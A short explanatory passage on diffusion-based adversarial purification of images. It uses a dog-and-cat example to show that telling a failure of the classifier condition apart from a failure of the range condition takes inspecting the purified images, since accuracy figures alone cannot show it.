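People would have to look at the purified images to tell which condition a diffusion purifier violates, because accuracy figures alone can't show it. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for a purified picture of a dog. The classifier condition has failed if the picture still shows a dog, while the range condition has failed if the purifier has turned the dog into something closer to a cat.
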